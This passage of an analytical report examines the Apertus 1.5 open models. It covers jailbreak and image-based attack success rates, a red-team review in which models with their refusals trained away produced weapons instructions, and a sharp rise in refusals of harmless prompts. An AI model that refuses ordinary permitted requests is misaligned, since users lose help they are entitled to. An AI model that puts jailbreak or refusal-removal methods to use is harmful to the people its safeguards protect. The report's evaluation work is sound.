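The team tested the models' resistance to misuse with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set. Some prompts ask directly, while others are jailbreaks that people wrote to get around a model's refusals. A separate model classifies each attack as successful or not. Between versions 1.0 and 1.5, the success rate fell from 35.2 to 26.5 percent for the 8B model and from 31.9 to 29.1 percent for the 70B.

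The 8B model's average combines very different results for direct requests, which succeeded 1.3 percent of the time, and jailbreaks, which succeeded 31.5 percent of the time. Only 1.6 percent of the whole set succeeded against Qwen3.5 9B, so much stronger resistance is possible at about this size. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did worse than Apertus, at 39.2 percent. When the attacker put the harmful request into an image, attacks succeeded 38.0 percent of the time on the 8B model, 28.5 percent on the 70B, and 22.0 percent on Qwen's 8B vision model.

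Results on toxic language are mixed. Both models improved on ToxiGen, a test of recognising hateful statements, with the 70B model rising from 62.5 to 86.8 percent. But the team used ToxiGen to guide its alignment work, so that gain is weaker evidence than the result on HarmBench, which the team kept out of that work. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, written in several languages, the measured toxicity of the models' replies rose from 4.7 to 7.9 percent for the 8B model and from 3.7 to 7.0 percent for the 70B.

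The added caution also led to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The team measured it with the hard part of OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that are meant to be harmless but resemble harmful ones, as a question about killing a frozen computer program might. Between supervised finetuning and the final model, refusals rose from 3.6 to 81.5 percent at 8B and from 2.9 to 67.6 percent at 70B. These increases are large enough to need an explanation, although the figures are not true rates of over-refusal because some of the prompts deserve a refusal.

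The 8B model's refusal rate rose from 7.6 to 79.0 percent during preference training, and the charter stage added only 2.5 points. Perhaps the judge rated refusals as more helpful whenever a prompt sounded dangerous, and the model learned to refuse based on how a prompt sounds. The model now refuses most requests that look suspicious, yet it still complies with nearly a third of requests that use a known jailbreak.

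### Invented facts

Language models also hallucinate, or state false things as fact. HalluLens, a suite of hallucination tests, includes questions about things that don't exist, which a model should decline to answer. The 8B model declined 27.0 percent of these questions in version 1.0 and 87.1 percent in version 1.5. The 70B model's rate rose from 61.5 to 87.9 percent.

The models did not improve in the same way on short factual questions about real things. The 8B model's share of correct answers fell from 18.8 to 15.2 percent, and it hallucinated on 71.5 percent of the questions, about as often as before. The 70B model's hallucination rate rose from 54.0 to 59.6 percent. The models still attempted more than eight in ten of these questions, so their improvement on invented entities comes from better detection of fake names, not from a general reluctance to answer. They did not get better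 at detecting when their recall of real things is unreliable.

The team has also looked for signs of hallucination inside the model. Apertus Claritas, a public platform launched with version 1.5, collects studies of the models' inner workings, including studies that failed. One study tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals and predicts whether it is hallucinating. The probe worked on Llama 3.1 8B but at first failed on Apertus 8B. The researchers found that the signals in Apertus grow about a hundredfold towards the deeper layers. Once they corrected for this, the probe reached a score of 0.90, meaning it would rank a hallucinated statement above a sound one nine times out of ten. Outsiders can do this sort of work only if a model's weights and intermediate checkpoints are open. The study also led the team to revisit a detail of pretraining.

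### Stereotypes

In December 2025, Swissinfo's *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* tested version 1.0 of Apertus by asking it to invent people. For a single engineer who plays video games, it produced a 30-year-old man born in Zurich, and for a cleaner with three children who loves to cook, a 40-year-old Puerto Rican woman named Maria Rodriguez. When asked to describe men and women, it gave answers similar to ChatGPT's, but added that every person is unique.

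Bettina Messmer, one of the main developers, replied that the team had filtered the data before training and had not corrected the outputs afterwards. She said the first version did not specifically address gender inclusivity, and the team would like to work with experts on this. Swissinfo used only a few prompts, so its test shows that the stereotypes exist but not how common they are.

Version 1.5 scores better on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes. The 8B model's score rose from 65.2 to 67.6 percent and the 70B's from 68.6 to 80.5 percent. But choosing between given answers is much easier than inventing a person, and the team also used BBQ to guide development. Someone should run the journalists' prompts a few hundred times on the new models and count how often the answers are stereotyped.

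### Why refusals cannot secure an open model

A jailbreak rate of 30 percent would be alarming if refusals were the main protection against serious misuse. Xu and colleagues argue that for an open model they can't be. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone can download the weights and train the model further.
2. Further training can remove the refusals.
3. Refusals therefore can't stop a determined person from misusing the model.
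4. So it is safe to publish the weights only if the model would give that person little real help even without refusals.

The download gate doesn't change the first step, since it only records a promise and an email address. The second is well supported, because the team made versions of its own release candidates with the refusals removed. The third follows, but only for determined people. Many users will use Apertus through a hosted service with its refusals intact, and users such as confused teenagers won't retrain a 70B model to remove them. Refusals are worth having for these users, and over-refusal matters for the same reason.

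The fourth step depends on what "little real help" is compared with. The team sometimes compares Apertus with what a person could find on the web, and sometimes with other open models whose refusals people have already removed. Comparing it with other models can justify too much, because if every developer may release whatever is no worse than the last release, the accepted level of danger can only go up. Comparing it with the web is safer, although a model can also help by explaining and organising public material.

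### The review before release

The team tests every release candidate by hand to check whether it meets this standard, and a single risk that is both serious and likely can block the release. The testers work in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian in Cyrillic script. They also test the stripped versions for malicious uses such as weapons and child sexual abuse. The safety lead then recommends whether to release the model.

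The stripped models produced realistic-looking instructions for chemical, radiological and explosive weapons. In the cases examined, the instructions were not sufficient for someone working at home and did not go beyond what is on the web. The testers found no useful military information. The stripped models were no more compliant with requests about sexual abuse than other models of their size.

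The Serbian results were worse in several areas. The models refused requests about weapons less often, didn't consistently warn about harmful health advice, and were more willing to accept a false claim that a real person had been sued. The team judged none of this serious enough to block the release. But Apertus's developers advertise its many languages, and a review in five of them provides little evidence about its safety in the rest.

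Three outside bodies had early access to the models. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, tested whether they could help with cyberattacks and found them of limited use, and much less useful than other common open-weight models. The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the Swiss defence department, assessed overall risk. Spiez Laboratory, the federal centre for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, received access to test the models' knowledge of weapons, but Xu and colleagues do not give its conclusions separately.

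Another 15 organisations checked whether the models were ready for practical use. One of them, OnPrem.ai, found that the 70B candidate could call an external tool and then invent the tool's reply. The team corrected the faulty setting before release.

The team keeps its manual test criteria secret because they could help an attacker, and provides the full review report only on request. This secrecy is sensible for weapons, but outsiders have to take the most important safety finding largely on trust, whereas they can rerun HarmBench themselves. The team also doesn't report its manual tests on suicide and self-harm, because it could not guarantee that they measured the right thing, and it ran out of time to finish adding a benchmark on how people relate to AI.

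### More capable successors

A safety argument that rests on limited capability gets weaker as the model becomes more capable. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, have already risen slightly, from 51.4 to 53.5 percent for the 8B model and from 54.9 to 56.7 percent for the 70B. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models' general improvement.

The review also limits its weapons scenario to a moderately skilled person who works at home and learns by prompting the model. It leaves out making biological weapons, which requires special equipment, and nuclear weapons, whose components are hard to obtain. Xu and colleagues say such tests are important for frontier models but not a primary concern for a medium-sized one like Apertus. That is defensible today, but it would be much less so for a model that could guide a trained biologist through a difficult experiment, since the biologist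 may already have the equipment.

Jaggi told ti&m that the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the commercial frontier, and that fully open models are a few months behind the open-weight ones. If he is right, developers of fully open models will need the frontier tests soon after the frontier companies do. He also said the team planned a completely new foundation model towards the end of the year. It would use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token.

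The team could fail such a model in review and withhold its weights, but the model would then not be open. It could also try to remove dangerous material before pretraining, although others could train the missing knowledge back in. If a successor crosses the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, the team will be legally required to evaluate it.

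## Sovereign AI: performance, use and Switzerland's place in AI governance

On its website, the Swiss AI Initiative presents Apertus as a "Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI". Sovereign AI is AI that a country or institution can inspect, run and change without depending on a foreign supplier. Antoine Bosselut, one of the project's leads, made the political case for it in Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants*, saying that the developers of ChatGPT or Claude could cut Switzerland off overnight or pass all its data to the US government. He saw the same danger with Chinese models.

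These are dangers of using a model on someone else's servers. If a canton downloads the weights of Alibaba's Qwen and runs them on its own machine, Alibaba can't switch the model off or read the canton's documents. Bosselut's argument therefore supports open weights in general, and a Swiss model needs further justification.

### What Apertus delivers

Apertus's clearest advantage over Qwen or Llama is that users can inspect how its training data was chosen. A canton can look up which datasets the Apertus team used and how the team filtered them. The exception is the undisclosed training data of the outside models that generated or scored some of the material.

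Apertus is also easy to run locally. Xu and colleagues report that the company OnPrem.ai shrank the 70B model to 49 GiB by storing many of its parameters with fewer bits. It then fits on a single 96 GB graphics card. Organisations without such hardware can use one of several hosts. In September 2026 the team timed five of them along with its own service, and replies of the same length took between 1.9 and 4.3 seconds. Customers can switch hosts and keep the same model, although the team could not establish whether all the hosts give equally good answers. CSCS (2026) announced a service for Swiss academics. Qwen and Llama users can also run their models locally and switch hosts.

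Retraining can mean adapting the finished model, which many organisations can do, or repeating the whole process, which takes millions of GPU-hours. Switzerland can repeat the whole process because it has the Alps supercomputer and people who know how to use it. This is probably the best argument for building a model in Switzerland. If Meta and Alibaba stopped publishing weights, the Swiss could keep their old copies of Llama and Qwen, but they would need their own training team to produce a successor. Aldo Podestà, co-founder of the Swiss AI company Giotto, made a similar point to Swissinfo, comparing control of AI to control of electricity.

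Apertus depends on foreign hardware and models. Alps runs on Nvidia chips, and the American company HPE had to correct a fault in the network software during the training of version 1.0. Chinese and American models generated reasoning examples for version 1.5, and Qwen evaluated its answers. GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model, produced some of the test scores that guided development.

Most of these dependencies would not stop Apertus immediately. The chips in Lugano and a downloaded copy of Qwen would keep working after an export ban, but they could be hard to replace. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration left Switzerland off its list of close allies with nearly unrestricted access to advanced AI chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply, but a later administration could bring it back. People can therefore use the finished model largely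 independently of foreign suppliers, but building the next one still depends on them.

### Is it good enough?

The table gives percentages from Xu and colleagues for the larger Apertus models and three others. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is fully open, while Qwen and Llama are open-weight. MATH-500 contains competition-style maths problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. BFCL tests whether it correctly calls external tools, such as a weather service. Thinking mode was off in the first four rows.

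| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Qwen3.5 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 89.5 | 87.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 89.6 | 75.0 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 96.2 | 85.0 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 90.2 |
| Tool use (BFCL v3, single-turn) | 58.0 | 70.1 | 73.8 | not reported | 71.6 |

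Version 1.5 is a large improvement on 1.0 but is still behind Llama 3.3, which Meta released nineteen months earlier in December 2024, in every row. The Swiss AI Initiative advertises Apertus as competitive with top open models of its size, which is fair for instruction following and tool use but not for mathematics or coding.

The comparison with OLMo is the most awkward for the Swiss team because OLMo is also fully open and has less than half as many parameters, yet it leads in every area except instruction following. The gap widens when the models can reason before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, the 70B Apertus scores 27.9 percent and the thinking version of OLMo scores 80.0 percent. So full openness alone can't explain why Apertus lags. Its stricter data rules, the effort spent on so many languages and the early end of the 70B model's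 pretraining may each account for some of the difference.

The 8B model does better against models of its size. It scores 87.1 percent on IFEval, ahead of OLMo 3 7B (82.8) and Qwen3.5 9B (84.3). It also beats OLMo on MMLU but trails it by 26 points in mathematics.

On SwitzerlandQA, a test of knowledge about Switzerland, Apertus 70B scored 69.8 percent, well above OLMo's 61.4 but below Llama and Qwen, which both scored about 74. Apertus does lead in Romansh, the country's smallest national language. Bilingual raters scored translations from German into Sursilvan, a Romansh variety, from 0 to 100 without knowing which model had produced them. Apertus 1.5 8B averaged 77.1, compared with 51.8 for version 1.0 and 3.5 for EuroLLM 22B, a much larger European model. The raters came from the team and its professional network, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to bias. Every model tested translated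 poorly into Bernese German, with Apertus 1.5 scoring 34.2.

Version 1.0 of the 70B model could rarely make several tool calls at once, and version 1.5 has mostly fixed this. However, the tool-use score comes from a test that covers only single exchanges. An AI agent that books a trip has to make a call, consider the result and decide what to do next, and the released models don't combine thinking with tool calls. Xu and colleagues write that they did not design this release's post-training for agents.

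### The critics and the team's reply

Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, recalls that some users called the model "unusable" within weeks of its launch. Winkler's *Apertus tested* gives examples of what they may have encountered. The 70B model mixed true and false statements about a German publishing house and wrongly counted two e's in "strawberry". It began repeating itself when asked for Ladin, a small Alpine language. But its French was excellent, and it translated well into Romansh.

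Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, an AI company in Ticino, estimated that Apertus 1.0 was about two years behind the best US models when it came out. Artificialy builds products on Apertus, so he has no obvious motive to understate its performance. His estimate is also plausible because version 1.5 still trails Llama 3.3, which was not the best US model even in 2024.

Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, replied that the team never designed Apertus to rival ChatGPT, but as a foundation for others to adapt. This is a fair answer to someone who expected a polished chatbot, but less convincing to a company choosing a foundation, because Qwen is also one and starts from a higher level. Before any post-training, Qwen3.5 27B scores 84.9 percent on a version of MMLU where Apertus 1.5 70B scores 67.0. The company's reason for choosing Apertus would have to be its documented data, its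 languages or its Swiss origin.

### Who uses it

Ibrahim reported four million downloads from Hugging Face at the start of September 2026, and by late October Swissinfo put the figure above six million. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one automated system can fetch the same model repeatedly. Lavrovsky gave a more informative count. He knew of at least 70 deployments and more than a hundred derived versions, but acknowledged that how far the model's potential has become real use and value remains an open question.

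The canton of Ticino is the best example so far. Its administration handles sensitive documents in many languages, and its computing centre has installed a closed in-house translation tool built on Apertus, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. The migration office benefits most. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy called its needs "almost the perfect embodiment of the model's strengths". On an automatic test with Swiss government texts, the 8B Apertus model scores within a point of EuroLLM 22B and Google's Gemma 4 31B in every language pair tested. Apertus is therefore a good choice for Ticino, though not the only one, as Gemma could also run in-house.

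In Singapore, the SEA-LION project adapted Apertus and other models to Southeast Asian languages. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that the project used Apertus because it is fully open, and researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model. Qwen would not have met that need. EPFL has used Apertus in MeditronFO, a fully open framework for clinical models. The EPFL AI Center's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* describes an experimental assistant built on Apertus by Current AI, an international partnership for public AI.

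The largest potential audience is at Proton, a Swiss company known for private email, which added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant Lumo in September 2026. Anchisi writes that tens of millions of users can now select the model, though fewer may actually do so. Users can also choose to send anonymised feedback on Apertus's answers, which the researchers may use to improve it. This feedback may matter more than the size of the audience, because commercial developers have long had feedback from real-world use and the Apertus team had none.

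### Liip's experiment

Liip (2026), a digital agency in Zurich, published the most detailed account of Apertus in daily use. Liip's ZüriCityGPT answers residents' questions about the city by retrieving relevant pages from the city's website and having a language model write an answer from them. From September 2025, Liip ran one version of the service on Apertus 1.0 70B and another on OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini, using the same documents for both.

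Apertus gave an acceptable answer 82 percent of the time and GPT-4o-mini 81 percent. On the stricter standard of a good answer, Apertus scored 55 percent and GPT-4o-mini 72 percent. On faithfulness, which measures how well the sources support an answer, Apertus scored 0.50 and GPT-4o-mini 0.79.

Liip found that the faithfulness score also penalises a model for saying that it cannot answer when the information is available, so 0.50 doesn't mean that Apertus invented half of what it wrote. The retrieval software also contributed to at least one mistake, when it did not find the newest page and Apertus gave a population figure for Zurich from 2013. Liip collected over 39,000 conversations with GPT-4o-mini and only 3,400 with Apertus, often on different questions, and does not present the results as a scientific study. Still, GPT-4o-mini was a cheap model from 2024, and Apertus should have been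 able to match it.

Version 1.5 narrowed the gap. Josef Kruckenberg, who heads Liip's generative AI projects, told Ibrahim that the new version follows instructions better and more often declines to answer when it lacks information, but still lags on faithfulness, Liip's most important criterion. For a city, an answer that strays from the official page can send someone to the wrong office or make them miss a deadline. Liip had not used Apertus for any client because it felt the model wasn't ready.

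The reliability of Apertus therefore depends on the task, as Andreas Krause argued about trustworthiness in general. It is good enough for translation that an official checks, and probably for drafting. A public chatbot that uses Apertus needs testing on its own documents first, and an agent that acts without supervision needs a different model.

### The share of Alps and the date of Apertus 2.0

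Closing the gap would take more computing time, and Lavrovsky acknowledges that people disagree about how much of the public supply Apertus should get. The project received 9 million GPU-hours for version 1.5, nearly half of the Swiss AI Initiative's yearly allotment. About 2 million of those hours went into the logged production runs of pretraining, and the rest went to other work, such as trial runs, post-training and evaluation.

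Other researchers could have used those hours for medical or climate models. However, many groups can reuse Apertus, which is well documented, and the project does not always get priority on Alps. For about two weeks, the team had to train at night and on weekends because another user needed the whole machine. The way the Initiative allocates computing time still invites suspicion, because four of the six voting members of its steering committee also appear in the Apertus 1.5 report, Bosselut and Martin Jaggi as leads and Krause and Ana Klimovic as advisers. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small country, but adding a few voting members from fields that compete for the machine would make the allocation easier to defend.

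The official roadmap now schedules Apertus 2.0 for 2027, according to Ibrahim. Jaggi had earlier spoken of a completely new foundation model towards the end of 2026. The team's first targets for the next generation include fewer invented answers to short factual questions and a model that can reason while it uses tools.

### Swiss rules for AI

In February 2025 the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, chose to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and adapt existing laws sector by sector rather than pass a general AI law like the EU's. General rules would apply mainly where fundamental rights are at stake. The Council asked for a draft law for public consultation by the end of 2026.

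The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. States that join its AI convention must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also provide for risk assessments and give people a way to challenge harmful decisions. Each state can either apply the convention's duties to other private companies or address the risks by other means. Research on systems not yet in use is mostly exempt. Swiss rules based on the convention would therefore probably affect Ticino's migration office, a public authority that uses AI, more than the universities that trained the model.

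When the government reviewed progress on 28 October 2026, it was still preparing the binding measures. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reports that guidelines and voluntary commitments will supplement them, and that an inventory is to show where public authorities use AI and what risks this creates. After the consultation, parliament has to pass the law, and voters can demand a referendum. New duties for Swiss AI developers will therefore not take effect soon, and for now the EU's AI Act is the more demanding law for Apertus.

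The government also prefers light rules internationally. Albert Rösti, the responsible minister, welcomed international governance of AI in July 2026 provided it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). His view matters because Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. The Federal Council set out the summit's broad outlines in August, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

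National Council members from all parliamentary groups have demanded that the summit put global AI risks at its centre, according to Schurter's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026). Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 co-signatories went further with a motion asking the government to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty on severe risks from especially capable AI. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the Federal Council shared some of the concern but opposed the motion. The motion would still bind the government if both chambers passed it.

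A treaty of that kind could eventually affect Apertus too. If it prohibited publishing the weights of models above a certain capability limit, today's Apertus models would probably fall well below that limit, but a much stronger successor might exceed it.

### What the universities contribute

The ETH AI Center and its partners are prominent in international AI policy circles, but much of this prominence does not amount to influence. The centre co-founded AI House Davos, which hosts talks and panels during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting. Ministers and company heads meet researchers there, which may well change some minds, but no one can trace any effect on laws or treaties. The Swiss institute SNAI also has an agreement with Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, to cooperate on open models. The agreement's value will depend on the models and research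 it produces.

The meetings of open-model builders are closer to the centre's own expertise. Around 50 initiatives and organisations attended the first, in Geneva, shortly before the release of Apertus 1.0, according to EPFL AI Center's *A language model built for the public good*. The Swiss AI Initiative's *International Open-Source LLM Builders Summit* announced that policymakers would also attend the second, in Lausanne in February 2026. Its closing discussion was about how to share knowledge without losing healthy competition, according to EPFL AI Center's *Open-Source LLM Builders Summit* (2026). Another summit followed in September 2026 under the heading "Blueprints for Global Collaboration".

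Some collaboration already happens. Valentina Pyatkin sat on the Lausanne summit's scientific committee for Ai2, the developer of OLMo, and is on the core team of Apertus 1.5. OLMo is ahead of Apertus in mathematics and coding, so such exchanges could help Apertus more than another declaration would.

The Swiss foreign ministry launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) in Davos in 2024 with ETH Zurich, EPFL and other partners to give researchers in poorer countries access to supercomputers and expertise. The government could not carry out this part of its foreign policy without the universities and CSCS. One can judge ICAIN by how many GPU-hours those researchers receive and what they do with them.

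The clearest case of influence on governance is Krause's work on the United Nations advisory body. In 2024 the body recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue between governments, and the General Assembly set up both in 2025. Krause was one of nearly 40 members, so the credit is widely shared. It is unclear whether the centre had any part in the Federal Council's choice of sector rules in Switzerland.
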